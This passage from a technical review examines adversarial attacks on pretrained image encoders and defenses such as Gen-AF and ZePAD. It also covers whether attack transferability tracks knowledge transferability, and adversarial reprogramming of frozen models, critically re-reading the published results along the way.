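| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

All three attacks were least effective after full fine-tuning, but the protection against DTA was small and mostly limited to DINO models. DTA's success rate on those models was 88.1% with full fine-tuning, 94.3% with LoRA and 95.9% with AdaptFormer. On AugReg models, the rate was slightly higher with full fine-tuning (96.4%) than with LoRA (95.8%) or AdaptFormer (95.2%). The largest difference was on house numbers with the DINO encoder, where DTA's success rate was 37.1% with full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer.

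DTA's success rate also had little room to rise. On datasets with ten equally common classes, an attack that reduces the model to guessing scores about 90%. These rates also include errors on clean images, so some of the gap between fine-tuning methods could reflect differences in clean accuracy. A separate test makes that less likely. On an encoder that other researchers had adversarially pretrained, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar clean accuracy, but the attacks succeeded nearly 10 percentage points more often against LoRA.

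None of these experiments includes a linear probe, but Lei and colleagues did compare frozen features with full fine-tuning on STL-10. After fine-tuning, the targeted attack still succeeded on more than 99% of images on average for five of six encoders. For the sixth, ReSSL, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 84.3%. They suggest that the encoder's weights hardly change during fine-tuning. However, the comparison left out the three encoders on which attacks crafted with CIFAR-10 had done worst against frozen features, so it may understate how much fine-tuning weakens the attack.

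These results suggest that full fine-tuning mainly stops attacks that were already poorly matched to the encoder. A developer cannot rely on it to stop an attack that causes a large feature shift, at least when the pretrained weights remain a good starting point for the new task.

### Images used to craft the attack

AdvEncoder involves three datasets: the encoder's pretraining data, the images used to compute the perturbation, and the downstream data. The table shows the average of Zhou and colleagues' success rates over the 14 training methods, in percent. GTSRB is a set of German road signs.

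| Downstream data | CIFAR-10 encoder, CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 encoder, ImageNet images | ImageNet encoder, CIFAR-10 images | ImageNet encoder, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| STL-10 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| GTSRB | 85.2 | 90.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | 79.6 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 78.8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when the crafting images resemble the pretraining and downstream data. Some of the averages fit this conclusion. Switching the crafting images from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet helped the attack most on STL-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet.

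But ImageNet images were better in seven of the eight comparisons, even for attacking road-sign classifiers on a CIFAR-10 encoder. ImageNet is more varied, and variety may matter as much as similarity to the victim's data. Similar subjects also did not ensure success. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes, yet perturbations crafted on CIFAR-10 worked much better on road signs than on STL-10. Road signs may be easier to disrupt because GTSRB has 43 classes, many of which differ only in small details.

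The targeted attack shows a clearer effect of the crafting data. These are its average success rates on frozen CIFAR-10 encoders, in percent:

| Crafting images | CIFAR-10 victims | STL-10 victims | Animals-10 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 60.8 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Animals-10 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 97.7 |

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse on Animals-10 than one trained on Animals-10 did on CIFAR-10. The distance between the two datasets is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Moving from tiny training pictures to more detailed ones may be harder than moving the other way. The same asymmetry appeared on CLIP's image encoder. The attack succeeded on 67.7% of images from CIFAR-10 to Animals-10, and on at least 97% in every other combination.

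The encoder's training method affected the attack's success even more than the data used to craft it. When the targeted attack was transferred from CIFAR-10 to Animals-10, its success rate ranged from 21.2% for MoCo v3 to 98.3% for SupCon, although all the encoders had the same architecture and pretraining images.

DTA optimizes the perturbation on the image that the attacker wants to submit, so the attacker doesn't need to collect images resembling the victim's. This takes more computation for each image.

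### Retraining the encoder

A developer who keeps the encoder frozen can do little about these attacks. The attacks shift the features in the same way whatever head is used, so a more robust head can only rely less on the features that shift most, which may be the ones the task needs. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that after adversarial training of the head alone, AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's attack still had average success rates above 50% on road signs. Blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the images before classification also failed to stop the attacks, and the stronger alterations made the models much less accurate.

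The paper's defense, Gen-AF, first adversarially trains the whole model. It updates the encoder more slowly than the head, and a penalty limits changes in the relative distances between images in feature space. To recover accuracy, it then trains only the 20% of layers that contribute least to robustness, using clean images.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) instead combines three encoders in a defense called ZePAD. Two are public encoders that the developer adversarially fine-tunes, and the third learns only from the developer's own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD averages the heads' predictions, giving more weight to more confident heads.

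The table shows percent accuracy on STL-10, averaged over ten encoders for Gen-AF and eleven for the other rows. The attack is AdvEncoder, crafted on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255. The figures without a defense come from the ZePAD experiments, but Gen-AF's undefended models had nearly the same clean accuracy.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 encoders, clean | CIFAR-10 encoders, attacked | ImageNet encoders, clean | ImageNet encoders, attacked |
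|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 52.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Gen-AF | 78.8 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| ZePAD | 82.5 | 73.1 | 80.6 | 71.0 |

The ZePAD paper states that Gen-AF cuts clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the first figure is for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for one pretrained on ImageNet. In Gen-AF's own results for SimCLR, the training method used for both encoders, clean accuracy rose from 81.99% to 82.14% with CIFAR-10 pretraining and from 62.81% to 68.69% with ImageNet pretraining. However, when CIFAR-10 was used for both pretraining and the downstream task, Gen-AF lowered average clean accuracy from 93.1% to 85.5%.

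ZePAD's large gain in clean accuracy on ImageNet encoders probably comes from adding an encoder trained on the target data, rather than from adversarial training. The undefended model uses only one public encoder. A test with a DINO encoder on Animals-10 partly separates the effects of extra encoders and adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 35.5% without a defense, 59.4% with three encoders but no adversarial training, and 74.7% with the full defense. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding encoders that the attack had not targeted.

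Lei and colleagues designed ZePAD so that a developer could adversarially fine-tune it once and reuse it for other tasks. Reuse works less well when the datasets differ more. With CIFAR-10 encoders, accuracy under attack on road signs rose from 17.2% to 74.9% when the adversarial fine-tuning also used road signs, but only to 55.0% when it used CIFAR-10. On STL-10, which is much closer to CIFAR-10, the choice of fine-tuning dataset made no difference.

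### Attackers who know about the defense

The main tests of both defenses use perturbations computed on the original public encoder. An attacker who obtained the retrained weights could use them to compute new perturbations, but Gen-AF's experiments do not include this attack.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD against a stronger attacker, who had both public encoders that the defender started from. With CIFAR-10 encoders, accuracy under attack was 75.6% on STL-10, 89.1% on house numbers and 52.4% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker did not have the locally trained encoder. A full white-box attack would compute gradients through all three retrained encoders, their heads and the rule that combines them.

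Both sets of defense experiments used universal perturbations, apart from a separate test of patches on Gen-AF. Resistance to these attacks may not extend to perturbations made for each image. Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained an AugReg model on CIFAR-10 using Ban and Dong's universal perturbations. The model classified 97.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 26.3% under DTA. Training with DTA's perturbations instead raised accuracy under DTA to 87.8%, but lowered it to 90.5% under the universal attack and from 97.7% to 90.5% on clean images.

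The adversarially pretrained encoder provides a stronger test because the attacker can directly use its robust, public weights. It was trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255. At a budget of 10/255, every attack that Zheng and colleagues tried succeeded on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after LoRA, even counting images that the models misclassified without an attack. Downstream models can therefore inherit some of a public encoder's robustness as well as its weaknesses. However, the fine-tuned models' weights were still private, so this was not a full white-box test either.

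## Does attack transfer go with knowledge transfer?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* that if attacks transfer well between two models, one model's frozen features should be useful for the other's task, and that the reverse should also hold. The proposed link does not require a shared encoder.

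If attack transfer goes with knowledge transfer, a developer could use attacks to choose a pretrained model, and an attacker could choose a surrogate by how well its features suit the victim's task. The proof establishes a loose link between the two. In the researchers' experiment on dataset similarity, accuracy on the target task rose from 45% to 82%, while one of their two measures of attack transfer rose only from 0.31 to 0.36.

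### Measuring the two kinds of transfer

Take a frozen source model $f_S$ and a target task with inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. Liang and colleagues measure knowledge transfer by the loss that remains after fitting the best affine layer, which is a linear layer with a constant term:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(W f_S(x)+b,\ y\big)\big]$$

A lower loss means better knowledge transfer.

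They use two measures for attack transfer. Let $\delta_s(x)$ be the worst perturbation for a surrogate $s$ within the budget, and $\delta_v(x)$ the worst for a victim $v$. If $\ell$ measures how far an output moves, then

$$\alpha_1=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\ell\big(v(x),\,v(x+\delta_s(x))\big)}{\ell\big(v(x),\,v(x+\delta_v(x))\big)}\right]$$

An $\alpha_1$ of 0.3 means the transferred attack moves the victim's output 30% as far as the strongest attack computed on the victim itself would. For small perturbations and models with one output, $\alpha_1$ is the absolute value of the gradient alignment.

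The other measure, $\alpha_2$, concerns direction. Let $u_s(x)$ and $u_v(x)$ be unit vectors for the directions in which $\delta_s(x)$ moves the surrogate's and the victim's outputs. Then

$$\alpha_2=\Big\|\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_s(x)\,u_v(x)^\top\big]\Big\|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one output per model, each direction is just up or down. If the two outputs move the same way on 80% of inputs and opposite ways on 20%, $\alpha_2$ is 0.6. If they always move opposite ways it is 1, because an affine layer can correct a constant reversal by flipping the sign.

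Both measures lie between 0 and 1, but $\alpha_2$ is hard to interpret for models with several outputs. If attacks push a model's ten outputs in all directions equally often, even an exact copy of that model scores only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

### From attacks to gradients, functions and labels

The proof uses a reference model $f_T$ trained on the target data. It begins with the gradients, and asks how closely an affine layer $g$ on the source model can reproduce those of $f_T$. To first order, the smallest possible mismatch is

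$$\min_g \big\|\nabla f_T-\nabla(g\circ f_S)\big\|=\sqrt{1-r}\;\big\|\nabla f_T\big\|$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1 and generally increases with attack transfer. If $r$ is 0.75, the unmatched part is half the size of the original gradients.

This equation is exact, but $r$ depends on more than $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. It also depends on the worst attack perpendicular to the first one, the worst attack perpendicular to both of those, and so on, and on how strongly each model reacts. Liang and colleagues consider $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ the most influential.

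The next step goes from matching gradients to matching functions. The difference between two functions at a point is their difference at some starting point plus the accumulated difference in their gradients along a path. The path may pass through inputs that do not resemble the data, so the proof has to assume that gradients change smoothly. Let $h$ be the mismatch between $f_T$ and the best affine fit on $f_S$, and $h'$ the mismatch for the affine layer that best fits the gradients. Then

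$$\frac{1}{2B^2}\,\|h\|_{D}^2\ \le\ \|\nabla h'\|_{D_1}^2+\beta^2\,(B-\tau)_+^2$$

Here $B$ is the radius of the region containing the data, $\beta$ limits how quickly gradients change, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. One side uses the target data $D$, and the other uses $D_1$, which may differ from $D$ by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\tau$. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

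The bound is loose. Even if the gradients match perfectly, the last term disappears only when $\tau$ is at least $B$, so $D_1$ may lie as far from the target data as the data's own radius. A similar bound in the other direction, from functions to gradients, includes a factor of 9,216 for a CIFAR-10 image (three times the number of input values). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some tightness for a simpler statement.

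Finally, the proof replaces the reference model's outputs with the correct ones. This changes the best achievable loss by at most the reference model's error, $\|f_T-y\|$. That error may be large if little target data is available.

The full argument works in both directions for attacks computed on the target model and tried on the source model. An attacker without access to the victim would normally do the reverse, computing the attack on the source model and trying it on the target. For such attacks, good knowledge transfer implies a good match only if the target model has at least as many outputs as the source model, and even then the bound depends on the fitted layer.

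These bounds depend on the source dataset only through the model trained on it, so the theory cannot predict how much attack transfer declines as two datasets become less similar.

Liang and colleagues first checked the theory on small networks and artificial data with 50 input values. They made source models by adding increasing amounts of noise to a trained network's weights, and found that the gradient mismatch tracked the knowledge transfer loss. But this is an easy test of the theory that the two kinds of transfer decline together, because noise in the weights damages everything a network has learned at once.

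### Counterexamples in both directions

Liang and colleagues give an example in which attacks always transfer and knowledge does not. The models have a single input between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely:

$$f_T(x)=x^2,\qquad f_S(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(x)\,x^2$$

The worst perturbation for either model moves $x$ away from zero. With a budget of 0.1, an attack at $x=0.5$ raises both outputs from 0.25 to 0.36. At $x=-0.5$, it raises $f_T$ from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers $f_S$ from −0.25 to −0.36. The two outputs always change by the same amount, so $\alpha_1$ is 1. But they move in the same direction for positive inputs and in opposite directions for negative ones, so $\alpha_2$ is 0.

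An affine layer can multiply $f_S$ by a constant and add another, but it cannot flip the sign only for negative inputs. The affine layer that minimizes squared error ignores $f_S$ and always outputs 1/3, the average of $x^2$. If only the data change, so that the inputs range from 0 to 2, the two functions are identical, both measures are 1, and knowledge transfer is perfect.

Knowledge can also transfer when attacks do not. Suppose that $f_T(x)=x_1$ and the source model has two outputs, $f_S(x)=(x_1,\,10x_2)$. A probe that reads the first output solves the target task perfectly. But the strongest attack on the source model, bounded in Euclidean norm, changes only $x_2$, where the model is most sensitive, and leaves $f_T$ unchanged. Conversely, an attack on $f_T$ changes $f_S$ only a tenth as much as the source model's own worst attack would. The exact equation still holds because, unlike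 $\alpha_1$ alone, it accounts for how sensitive the source model is to each direction.

This second case may be common, because a large encoder has many features that a given task does not need, and an attack on the encoder may concentrate on those.

### Five architectures and four text datasets

In the first image experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new last layer on each for STL-10. They also trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10, computed PGD perturbations on it, and tested them on the five source models. The main perturbation budget was 0.1 (25.5/255), and they repeated the test at 2/255.

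| Source model | Accuracy on STL-10 (%) | $\alpha_1$, budget 0.1 | $\alpha_2$, budget 0.1 | $\alpha_1$, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3 | 0.346 | 0.189 | 0.099 |
| LeNet | 45.7 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
| AlexNet | 55.1 | 0.337 | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6 | 0.538 | 0.244 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 0.614 | 0.234 | 0.195 |

At the larger budget, $\alpha_1$ separates the two ResNets from the rest but does not rank the three weaker models. At 2/255, $\alpha_1$ matches feature quality less well, even though the theory assumes small perturbations. ResNet-50 has the best features but a lower $\alpha_1$ than LeNet.

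Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the transfer loss and $\alpha_1$. The negative sign favors their thesis, since a low loss means good knowledge transfer. But they calculated the correlation over individual images, so it mainly shows whether images with a high $\alpha_1$ also have a low loss. Across the five models in the table, accuracy and $\alpha_1$ correlate at about 0.86, which is just below the threshold of about 0.88 for statistical significance at the 5% level with five models.

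Architecture is also an obvious cause of both kinds of transfer. The target model is a ResNet-18, so the ResNets resemble it most, and they are better image classifiers than a fully connected network or LeNet. All five models learned from the same source dataset, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of dataset similarity.

The text experiment did vary the source data. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on short movie reviews (MR), Yelp reviews, AG news topics or fake news detection. They then adapted each model to IMDB movie reviews and ran the T3 attack, which alters the text.

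| Source dataset | Accuracy on IMDB (%) | $\alpha_1$, attack from IMDB model | $\alpha_1$, attack on IMDB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 89.3 | 0.743 | 0.584 |
| Yelp | 88.8 | 0.562 | 0.648 |
| AG | 87.6 | 0.295 | 0.293 |
| Fake news | 84.1 | 0.028 | 0.150 |

The order of the results mostly agrees with the thesis, but the sizes of the changes do not. Between MR and fake news, accuracy falls by about five points, while $\alpha_1$ falls by 96% in one direction and 74% in the other. The reported correlation, calculated over batches of text, is 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

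The accuracies probably vary little because all the models started from the same BERT weights and the researchers retrained every layer for one pass through the IMDB data. They therefore don't show how well each model's features would work if they were frozen. The labels may explain the large range of $\alpha_1$. MR, Yelp and IMDB models all distinguish positive from negative reviews, so words that fool one may well fool another, but there is no reason to expect the same words to fool a fake news detector.

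### Making the source data more similar

In the most relevant experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the image data but kept the architecture fixed. They split CIFAR-10 into five training sets with different proportions of animals and vehicles, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. The target model was another ResNet-18, trained only on the vehicles in STL-10. This time they crafted the attacks on the source models and tested them on the target model.

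They call the measure of closeness "similarity". It runs from 0% to 100%, apparently according to the share of vehicles in the source data.

| Similarity (%) | Accuracy on target task (%) | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25 | 45.7 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50 | 59.1 | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75 | 71.6 | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100 | 81.8 | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that a source model that transfers knowledge better also produces more transferable attacks. Comparing the least and most similar source models supports this, but the effect on $\alpha_1$ is very small. From the least similar to the most similar, accuracy rose by 82% of its starting value and $\alpha_1$ by 15%. Even the least similar model's attacks had 31% of the effect of the victim's own worst attack, compared with 36% for the most similar model's.

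They report a correlation of only −0.06 between the transfer loss and $\alpha_1$, so one explains less than half a percent of the variation in the other. They attribute this to noise in the values for individual images and consider the trend valid. Noise is a plausible reason, because accuracy and $\alpha_1$ correlate at about 0.95 across the five averages in the table. But a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep it is, so the effect could still be too small to matter to an attacker. The researchers also trained only one model for each level and give no range of variation, so repeating the experiment with different random seeds could change the increase of 0.048.

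The other measure, $\alpha_2$, rose much more, from 0.146 to 0.357, but it did not rise together with accuracy. Most of its increase came between 0% and 25% similarity, where accuracy hardly changed. From 25% to 100%, accuracy rose by 36 points, while $\alpha_2$ rose by only 0.052 and dipped along the way. Across the five models, the correlation between $\alpha_2$ and accuracy is about 0.64, well short of statistical significance.

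Perhaps the first vehicles in the training data make the source model's outputs change consistently with the target model's, and further vehicles mainly help it tell vehicle types apart. Changing the mix of classes might also affect $\alpha_2$ directly, since its maximum depends on how varied the output changes are.

Several features of the experiment could have kept $\alpha_1$ nearly constant. The source images all came from CIFAR-10, so even the animal pictures shared their size, format and collection method with the vehicle pictures. These properties may produce the same fragile patterns whatever the pictures show. A source dataset from another domain could have a larger effect, as the chest X-ray model did in Naseer and colleagues' experiments. The experiment also had no noise control, so some of the 31% may be general damage from the large budget of 0.1.

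The accuracy figures have a simpler explanation. A model trained only on vehicles has learned to distinguish a truck from a car, which a model trained only on animals never had to do. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain the same four types of vehicle, so the probe benefits directly from these more relevant classes. An untargeted attack depends less on matching classes, and a model may learn some of the features the attack disturbs as easily from animal pictures as from vehicle pictures.

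### Changing attack transfer directly

All these comparisons show only associations, so a third factor may affect both kinds of transfer. Liang and colleagues also tried to reduce attack transfer. They trained source models with a penalty on the gradient alignment between source and target, at five strengths, and then fitted a new last layer on STL-10.

Without the penalty, accuracy was 73.9% and $\alpha_1$ was 0.394. At a penalty of 2 they fell to 71.6% and 0.370, and at a penalty of 5 they partly recovered, to 72.2% and 0.378. Accuracy and $\alpha_1$ therefore fell and rose together, which is better evidence for a link than the comparison of architectures. But the changes are small, and the penalty may also have interfered with learning the source task. A stronger intervention would cut attack transfer substantially without making the source model less accurate.

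### Attack transfer and learning from a teacher

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tested a related claim with more models. They measured the similarity of 69 ImageNet classifiers by how well attacks transferred between them in both directions, then studied distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Unlike a linear probe, the student trains all its own weights and never uses the teacher's features.

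One study trained 25 small vision transformers, each with a different teacher. Overall, students learned slightly less from teachers when more attacks transferred between them, but the correlation (−0.32) was not significant. With transformer teachers, students learned more when more attacks transferred (0.70), while with other teachers they learned less (−0.51). Only the −0.51 correlation was significant. The reported p-values imply about seven transformer teachers and 18 others.

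Hwang and colleagues suggest that a similar teacher is easier to imitate, while a very different one keeps the student from overfitting. The best student had a convolutional teacher. Attack transfer can therefore indicate that two models are alike without showing that one is a useful teacher for the other.

Models that are similar on one dataset can remain similar after fine-tuning on another. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the 69 models on a flower dataset and kept the 16 that reached at least 95% accuracy. Attack transfer measured on ImageNet still helped predict which pairs would perform well when their predictions were averaged. But all these models were originally trained on the same dataset, so the result is more about similarity between models than between datasets.

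Shared pretraining is a likely reason for attack transfer and knowledge transfer to occur together. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ResNet encoders trained with and without labels. Encoders that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to produce more vulnerable linear probes on other datasets. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* finds that shared pretraining is strongly associated with attack transfer between detectors. If an encoder passes on both features and weaknesses, the two kinds of transfer will correlate across models that use it, even if neither predicts the other for models trained independently.

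Neither kind of evidence replaces a larger version of the similarity experiment. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews many measures of knowledge transfer and finds that none is best overall. Their rankings change with the source models, the datasets and the evaluation method, so a small test can mislead. A convincing test of whether attack transfer predicts knowledge transfer would need dozens of independently trained source models and a comparison with simple predictors, such as accuracy on the source task.

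### Do attack-resistant models have better features?

Adversarial training is another way to look for a link, because it changes both the attacks a model produces and the features it learns. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained ImageNet models on 12 image datasets. With frozen features, the adversarially trained models averaged 73.6% accuracy and the standard ones 68.5%, even though adversarial training had made the models less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning reduced the advantage from 5.1 points to about 0.7.

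Much of the benefit came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without them, the average gain with frozen features was 2.7 points. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) later reported that adversarial training lowered average linear-probe accuracy across 19 datasets by 1.8 points. The table compares the changes, in percentage points, for the datasets the two studies share.

| Target dataset | Salman and colleagues | Kihara and colleagues |
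|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +21.1 | +14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.2 | +10.8 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Pets | +0.2 | −3.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | +2.8 | −7.8 |
| Cars | +6.8 | −8.7 |
| DTD (textures) | +0.1 | −9.1 |
| Flowers | +0.2 | −9.4 |
| Food | +3.6 | −9.5 |

The studies agree on the CIFAR datasets but disagree on most of the others, probably in large part because they chose their models differently. Salman and colleagues searched for the best architecture and training budget for each dataset, while Kihara and colleagues used one adversarially trained ResNet-34 throughout. The best Euclidean training budgets that Salman and colleagues found were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other datasets. A single model that suits CIFAR may therefore be too robust for cars or flowers. Wider networks also helped robust models more than standard ones,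 which puts a small ResNet at a disadvantage.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best training budget depends on how fine the relevant details are, because a robust model learns to ignore small changes and some tasks depend on small differences. To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy on the other datasets then varied with training budget much as it did on CIFAR. They regard this result as support for their explanation but not as proof of it.

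The features may improve because of regularization rather than robustness itself, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*. Several of them also worked on the 2021 study of the two kinds of transfer. They point out that real images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and that an attack can move an image outside that part. A model's behavior there affects its robustness but not its accuracy on ordinary images from either dataset, so robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge transfer.

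Their experiments transferred frozen features from CIFAR-10 to SVHN (house numbers) and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When they kept the feature extractor's weights small by forcing the last layer's to be large, relative knowledge transfer improved and robustness fell, with a correlation of around −0.9. Blurring or shrinking the ImageNet training images also improved transfer to CIFAR-10 and reduced robustness. So for tiny target images, adversarial training may help by teaching a model to ignore fine detail, which simpler methods can also do.

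These results depend on a relative score:

$$(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}})-(\mathrm{acc}^{\text{std}}_{\text{target}}-\mathrm{acc}^{\text{std}}_{\text{source}})$$

where "std" marks a normally trained model. If regularization lowers source accuracy from 90% to 80% and leaves target accuracy at 60%, the score rises by 10 points although the features have become no more useful. Xu and colleagues report that regularization can also raise absolute target accuracy, but only in some cases.

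A developer may still prefer an adversarially pretrained encoder to make the target model robust. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of pretrained models and adversarial training methods. With linear probes, robustly pretrained models took the top eight places, but a second scoring rule that added up scores instead of ranks placed the same eight anywhere from 1st to 53rd.

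*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which robustness carries over completely. The model solves new classification tasks from examples in its input, without changing its weights. After adversarial pretraining on a family of simple tasks, it becomes an optimal robust classifier for each one as the number of examples grows. Standard pretraining does not achieve this even with unlimited data. However, adversarial pretraining can lower accuracy on clean inputs, and robust prediction needs more examples.

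Adversarially trained models can also be better surrogates, which would fit the idea that the two kinds of transfer go together. Awad and colleagues compared the pixels that most influenced a standard and an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained model relied more on the head, body and legs, while the standard model relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that many models use such recognizable parts, so perturbations that disrupt them transfer more widely. Such features might also be useful for new tasks.

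The amount of training that worked best was also similar for both kinds of transfer. For most datasets, Salman and colleagues' best budgets were about as small as those of the slightly robust surrogates that gave Springer and colleagues their best targeted attacks. But neither study measured both kinds of transfer on the same models. The losses on cars, flowers and food also show that a robust model can have worse features for a particular task, and there is no evidence that its attacks would be weaker on those tasks.

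### How an input attack differs from a linear probe

Both methods work best when the source model responds to features that matter for the target data, but only the probe learns from the target labels.

| | Untargeted input attack | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the target data | An image to perturb, but no labels; a universal perturbation needs no target images in advance | Labeled examples of every target class |
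| Can refit | Nothing once the attacker submits the image, unless the victim's answers allow further attempts | The weights and constants of the last layer, for each new encoder or task |
| Needs from the source model | Input gradients that align with the victim's | Features from which a linear layer can separate the target classes |
| Benefits from similar datasets because | Both models may learn the same fragile patterns | The encoder has learned distinctions that the new task requires |
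| Fails when | The perturbation exploits a weakness that only the surrogate has, or the budget ends before the victim's decision boundary | The encoder has discarded the necessary information, no linear boundary separates the classes, or there are too few labels |

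## Reprogramming a frozen model through its inputs

An input change can also make a frozen model perform a new task. Researchers call this reprogramming, or visual prompting when the inputs are images. The model's weights stay fixed and only the input changes, as in an attack. But the change is learned from labeled target data and judged by accuracy on the target task, as a linear probe is, which makes reprogramming a form of knowledge transfer.

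### A frame of pixels around a small picture

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, introduced the method. They place a small target image in the center of a picture large enough for an ImageNet model, then learn the pixels of the surrounding frame. If $\tilde X$ is the target image padded with zeros, the model receives

$$X_{adv} = \tilde X + \tanh(W \odot M)$$

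$W$ contains the learned values, and the mask $M$ is 0 where the target image is placed and 1 elsewhere. The tanh function keeps every frame pixel between −1 and 1, the model's normal input range. All target images get the same frame.

An ImageNet model has no output for "three squares", so the outputs need relabeling too. Elsayed and colleagues fixed an arbitrary map $h$ in advance, using the first ten ImageNet classes to represent the ten target classes. In their counting task, "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. They then chose $W$ to minimize

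$$-\log P\big(h(y)\mid X_{adv}\big)+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The gradient is backpropagated through the frozen model to the pixels, as in a targeted attack, but the same frame has to produce the right answer for every image.

The table shows test accuracy in percent for six ImageNet models. The shuffled version of MNIST scrambles the digits' pixels. The last column shows accuracy for the same architectures with random weights.

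| Model | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | MNIST, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

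The programs worked about as well on MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, which look nothing like photographs, as on ordinary digits. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that similarity between the old and new data does not explain reprogramming. However, MNIST is an easy test, since a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92% accuracy regardless of pixel order. The programs did much worse on CIFAR-10, where learned visual features should matter more.

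### How a fixed frame can change what a model computes

A linear model cannot be reprogrammed by adding a frame to its input image. If $v_x$ and $v_p$ are its weights on the image $x$ and the frame $p$, its output is $v_x\cdot x+v_p\cdot p$. The frame adds the same constant for every image, so it can make one class more likely but cannot change how the model processes the image.

In a nonlinear network, the frame can switch neurons off. Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(x,0)$, and the network outputs the first minus the second, which is always 0. If the frame adds −5 to the second neuron's input, that neuron outputs 0 whenever $x \le 5$. For those inputs, the network now outputs $\max(x,0)$, which distinguishes $x=1$ from $x=-1$.

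*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) builds a proof on this idea. For a two-layer network with random weights, no wider than its input dimension, the paper constructs a program that suppresses the neurons working against the new task. On simple artificial data with two classes, the reprogrammed network's expected accuracy approaches 100% as the input dimension grows.

Englert and Lazić also revisited the poor results for untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues had taken these results as evidence that the original task matters, but suggested that badly scaled random weights might also explain them. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using statistics collected during training. Englert and Lazić collected these statistics from 50 images of random noise and left the weights random. Six untrained networks then reached between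 72.0% and 91.8% accuracy on MNIST, with Inception-v3 at 90.2%. They also blended each digit faintly into the program instead of surrounding the digit with it, so normalization may not explain all of the improvement.

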